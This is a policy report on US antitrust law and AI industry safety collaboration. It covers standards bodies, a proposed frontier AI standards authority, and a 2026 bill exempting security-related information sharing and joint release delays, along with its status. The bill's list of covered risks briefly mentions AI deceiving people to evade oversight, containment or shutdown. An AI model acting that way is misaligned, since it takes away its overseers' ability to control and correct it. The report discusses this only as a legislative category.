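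An agreement to slow development would create the same exposure. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, and that the 1993 Act offers "only partial protection". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit that already makes such a claim, alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Three of the four belong to the Forum. If the plaintiffs prove the agreement they allege, neither route would limit the damages the companies owe.

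### A new authority for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another organization, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Since Meta belongs to the Forum, the three companies may find it easier to start a new body than to reform the existing one.

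The authority would have to meet the same definition of a standards development organization. If its three founders ran it alone, it would have no better claim to qualify than the Forum has with its six members. But it could adopt balanced committees and an appeals process before writing its first benchmark, when a plaintiff would have no disputed standard to challenge.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the new authority would be modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, which can discipline firms that break its rules. If the authority could punish a developer for releasing a model that failed a benchmark, it would be hard to call the benchmark voluntary, and the companies would have agreed to limit what they sell. The founders could reduce that risk by letting the authority publish benchmark results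 while each company decides what to release.

In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to regular meetings on safety standards and best practices. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The group overlaps with the Forum but leaves out Amazon and Microsoft. The Act does not protect a meeting just because the White House encouraged it. If the companies want to limit their liability to single damages for joint research at these meetings, they will need a written agreement that they disclose in time.

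## Bills and agency guidance for collaboration the Act does not reach

AI companies can limit what they owe under antitrust law for joint research by signing a written agreement and filing notice on time, but they cannot do the same for a promise to hold back their own models. The 2004 Act does not protect companies that take part in standards development, and the 1993 Act excludes most agreements about what the parties sell. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would exempt some of this conduct from antitrust law altogether. Republican Bob Latta and Democrat George Whitesides lead the House bill (H.R. 9914), and Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks lead the Senate bill (S. 5105).

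### Six security risks

The exemption applies only to work on "covered" risks. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six:

- a "covered nation", or an entity it controls, could steal, distill, weaponize, develop or deploy AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- AI could substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
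- AI could disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a likely serious effect on security or public health;
- AI could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down, for instance by deceiving them;
- AI could improve itself or other AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- AI could be open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of such a harm or benefits a covered nation.

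The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Just Security. If an American start-up or a French company distilled a US model, its competitors could use the exemption only if the copying created a substantial risk of one of the other harms, such as help with a weapon.

The list leaves out bias, privacy and most consumer protection. MLCommons's members could rely on the bill for a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since it covers "evaluating" and "testing" a covered risk. It would not cover a speed benchmark, or tests for most of the other harmful answers that AILuminate looks for. The bill would help only with benchmarks of the listed dangers, although a Google executive praised it for helping companies work on "much-needed standards and benchmarks" in a statement published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff in *Sens. Schiff and Banks,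 Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

### What companies could do together

The bill exempts two activities. The first is exchanging information or "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, to deal with a covered risk. The Frontier Model Forum's members could discuss how to counter distillation, a subject they have so far avoided on antitrust grounds. Companies would not need to sign a contract or file anything first, so two start-ups that found the same weakness could discuss it that day.

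In the second, companies agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Just Security gives examples of why they might. If several developers have similar new models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one to distill the capability, so a developer that restricts its model to trusted customers achieves little unless the others do the same. Developers might also want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but fear falling behind a competitor that allows less.

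Before a joint delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill contains no waiting period and does not require the Department's approval, so companies could start the delay the same day they give notice.

The sponsors' one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), overstates the limits on both activities. According to the summary, companies must notify the Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and other restrictions on AI, not for sharing information. The summary also lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that stays illegal, although in the bill that list limits only the exemption for sharing.

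The difference could matter most for boycotts. Suppose three developers identify a customer as a likely distiller and agree to refuse it access. Under the exemption for sharing, a court could call this a boycott and allow a suit against them. But the developers could describe the refusal as an agreement to limit the "use" of their models, give notice, and rely on the exemption for delays, which has no rule against boycotts. They would still have to prove that they acted only for security. Price fixing would almost certainly fail that test, but a refusal to serve a suspected distiller might pass it.

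### What companies would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defense. A company that relies on it must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose.

Companies that delay a model for safety will often gain something else, such as time to catch up with a competitor or lower computing costs. The definition depends on the purpose of the action, not its benefits, so an incidental gain should not defeat the defense, though an email from an executive who welcomed the chance to catch up might. A company that receives shared information must also have used it for security and set up reasonable internal controls against other uses, so a sales team with access to a competitor's list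 of suspicious accounts would be a serious problem.

The sponsors put the burden of proof in the text, which settles the question Judge Freeman left open about the 2004 Act in the NSS Labs case. This is the outcome the Justice Department wanted in 2019, and it carries the same risk of an expensive exchange of evidence before a court accepts the defense.

| | 2004 Act | Bill: sharing information | Bill: joint delays |
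|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The standards developer, but not its participants | Companies and other non-federal entities | Companies and other non-federal entities |
| For what conduct | Standards development activity | Exchanging information or assistance about a covered risk | Delaying or limiting AI to reduce a covered risk |
| After what step | Notification, for single damages; none for the rule of reason | No filing, but recipients need internal controls | Written notice to the Justice Department before the delay |
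| What an injured rival can recover | Actual loss from a notified developer; treble damages from participants with a commercial interest | Nothing if the defense succeeds; treble damages if it fails | Nothing if the defense succeeds; treble damages if it fails |

The last row assumes that the rival proves an antitrust violation. Suppose a joint delay costs a small company $10 million because it built its product around one of the delayed models. The company recovers nothing if the developers prove their defense, but they jointly owe it $30 million if they fail. Even with sincere motives, a standards developer with a valid notification would owe $10 million in either case, before interest and fees.

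The exemption also covers state antitrust law, because the bill takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from a 2015 cybersecurity statute that includes state laws consistent with the federal ones. On that wording alone, a state law stricter than federal law might count as inconsistent and so fall outside the definition and the exemption. The sponsors added a sentence treating the laws as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict", which reduces the problem but does not clearly remove it.

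### The government's power to stop a joint delay

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies whose conduct violates antitrust law. If the companies have proved their defense, the Attorney General would also have to show that their actions are reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. A delay could increase overall risk if, for example, it kept a defensive tool from hospitals while attackers already had an equivalent.

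Earlier drafts gave the government more control. Latta offered one in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) required companies to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General, and either could seek an injunction. Companies lost the exemption if either the FTC or the Attorney General determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Schiff and Banks's version, printed in the Congressional Record for July 13, left out the FTC, but companies still lost the exemption if the Attorney General made that determination.

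The bill introduced ten days later dropped the test. This gives companies more certainty, since an official can no longer remove their protection by making a determination. But the Attorney General also can't stop a sincere and effective safety agreement on the ground that it harms competition more than necessary. The companies would have to show that safety was their purpose, but not that they chose the least restrictive way to achieve it.

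Customers and competitors might not know about the agreement, because the Justice Department must withhold the notice from the public. The Department may use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Under the 2004 Act, by contrast, the Federal Register carries at least a general description of each notified activity.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The sponsors modeled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the 2015 law 20 months later. That law provided that private entities do not violate antitrust law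 when they share certain cybersecurity information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes.

Just Security considers the 2015 law a direct precedent, but acknowledges that it may not have changed much about what was legal. It mainly made companies and their lawyers more certain of what the law allowed. That supports the new bill's exemption for sharing, which uses almost the same language. It gives much less support to the exemption for delays, because companies that warn each other about malicious software are not agreeing to sell less, and their customers usually benefit at once.

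Congress also set the 2015 law to expire ten years after its passage, while the new bill has no expiry date. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law was due to lapse on September 30, 2025 and that Congress has extended it to December 11, 2026. The House's version of the defense bill would renew it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. The repeated short extensions show a drawback of expiry dates, since companies can't plan a long-term sharing program around a law that might lapse within weeks.

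### Agency guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce some of the uncertainty without Congress, but they offer less general advice than they did a few years ago. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

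In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, and the comment period closed in May. According to Just Security, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute and scholars at two other think tanks asked for guidance on AI security. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a safety zone for research collaborations with a market share of up to 25 percent. The safety zone might help start-ups, but the largest developers would probably exceed the limit if they worked together.

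The agencies had issued neither a replacement nor guidance specific to AI security by the summer, although the Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November. Companies can request an opinion on a particular plan through a Justice Department business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion, but the answer often takes months. This could work for a standing program like the Forum's but would be too slow for an urgent warning.

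Even good guidance would leave much of the risk, because it only describes when the federal agencies intend to sue. Private plaintiffs can still sue for treble damages, and state attorneys general can sue under federal or state law. A judge may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The customers already suing four AI companies over an alleged slowdown could continue their case even if both agencies publicly approved of the slowdown. A later administration can also withdraw the guidance, as happened in 2024.

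### The case against an exemption

The best-known general advice comes from the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created to review the antitrust laws. In its 2007 report, the commission recommended that Congress grant immunities rarely, and only when there is a clear case that the conduct would otherwise risk liability and serves a goal more important than competition. If Congress did grant an immunity, the commission wanted it to consider limiting it, for example by allowing single damages instead of giving full immunity, and setting an expiry date.

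The 2004 Act's cap on damages is close to that limited form, whereas the new bill would provide full immunity with no expiry date. Its supporters' case also differs in strength between the bill's two halves, information sharing and joint delays. They believe much information sharing is already legal, so the purpose of immunity there is reassurance. A joint delay is much more likely to be illegal now, but it also restricts competition more.

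The debate intensified in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI and for a narrow antitrust waiver. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He thought the companies wanted barriers against challengers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

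OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. His statement weakens the claim that antitrust law prevents cooperation, but only for talks like these, which appeared to concern safety work and not a joint slowdown. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

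Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The letter that damaged Hydrolevel fits that description. Another thought a standard-setting organization might handle safety concerns under existing law. A third preferred that the government regulate AI developers directly, saying they had shown they would not put safety first.

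One of the experts also cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. The expert concluded that agencies and courts should not weigh safety against harm to competition, and so favored guidance over an exemption.

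That precedent is a good argument for legislation, at least on joint delays. If courts won't count safety as a justification for restricting competition, agency guidance can't make a joint delay lawful, so Congress would have to authorize or order it. Guidance is much better suited to information sharing, where the agencies can explain how to cooperate without restricting what anyone sells.

The sponsors answer that the bill is narrow, pointing to the burden of proof, the advance notice, the required controls and the companies' continued liability for anything outside the listed risks. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, conceded that sharing between rivals can endanger competition but thought the bill kept that danger small (statement in Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). A Just Security article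 from an institute that advised the sponsors considers abuse "highly unlikely".

These safeguards are substantial for information sharing, because a company that shared prices or costs would lose the exemption. They are weaker for delays, because the burden of proof matters only if somebody sues, and a customer who can't see the notice may never learn that several companies agreed to hold back a product. AI Central adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring a summary of each notice to be published after a short interval and by ending each delay on a fixed date unless the companies justify an extension.

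### The bill's status in December 2026

Neither chamber appears to have acted on the bill as a standalone measure beyond referring it to committee. The House referred H.R. 9914 to its Judiciary Committee on the day Latta introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no later action. The Senate referred S. 5105 to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026).

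The defense bill, which Congress passes every year, offers a faster route. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, Bloomberg also reported, citing one unnamed person, that the proposal had become part of the bill. But on July 14 the Senate voted against opening debate on its version, so negotiators have had to work out a compromise without a Senate-passed text.

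As of December 4, congressional leaders were expected to release the final defense package within days, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Until then, it is unclear whether the package includes the exemption, and which version. Unlike the introduced bill, the June and July drafts would let the government withdraw protection from an unreasonably anticompetitive agreement. If the package omits the exemption and Congress does not pass the exemption separately, both bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).
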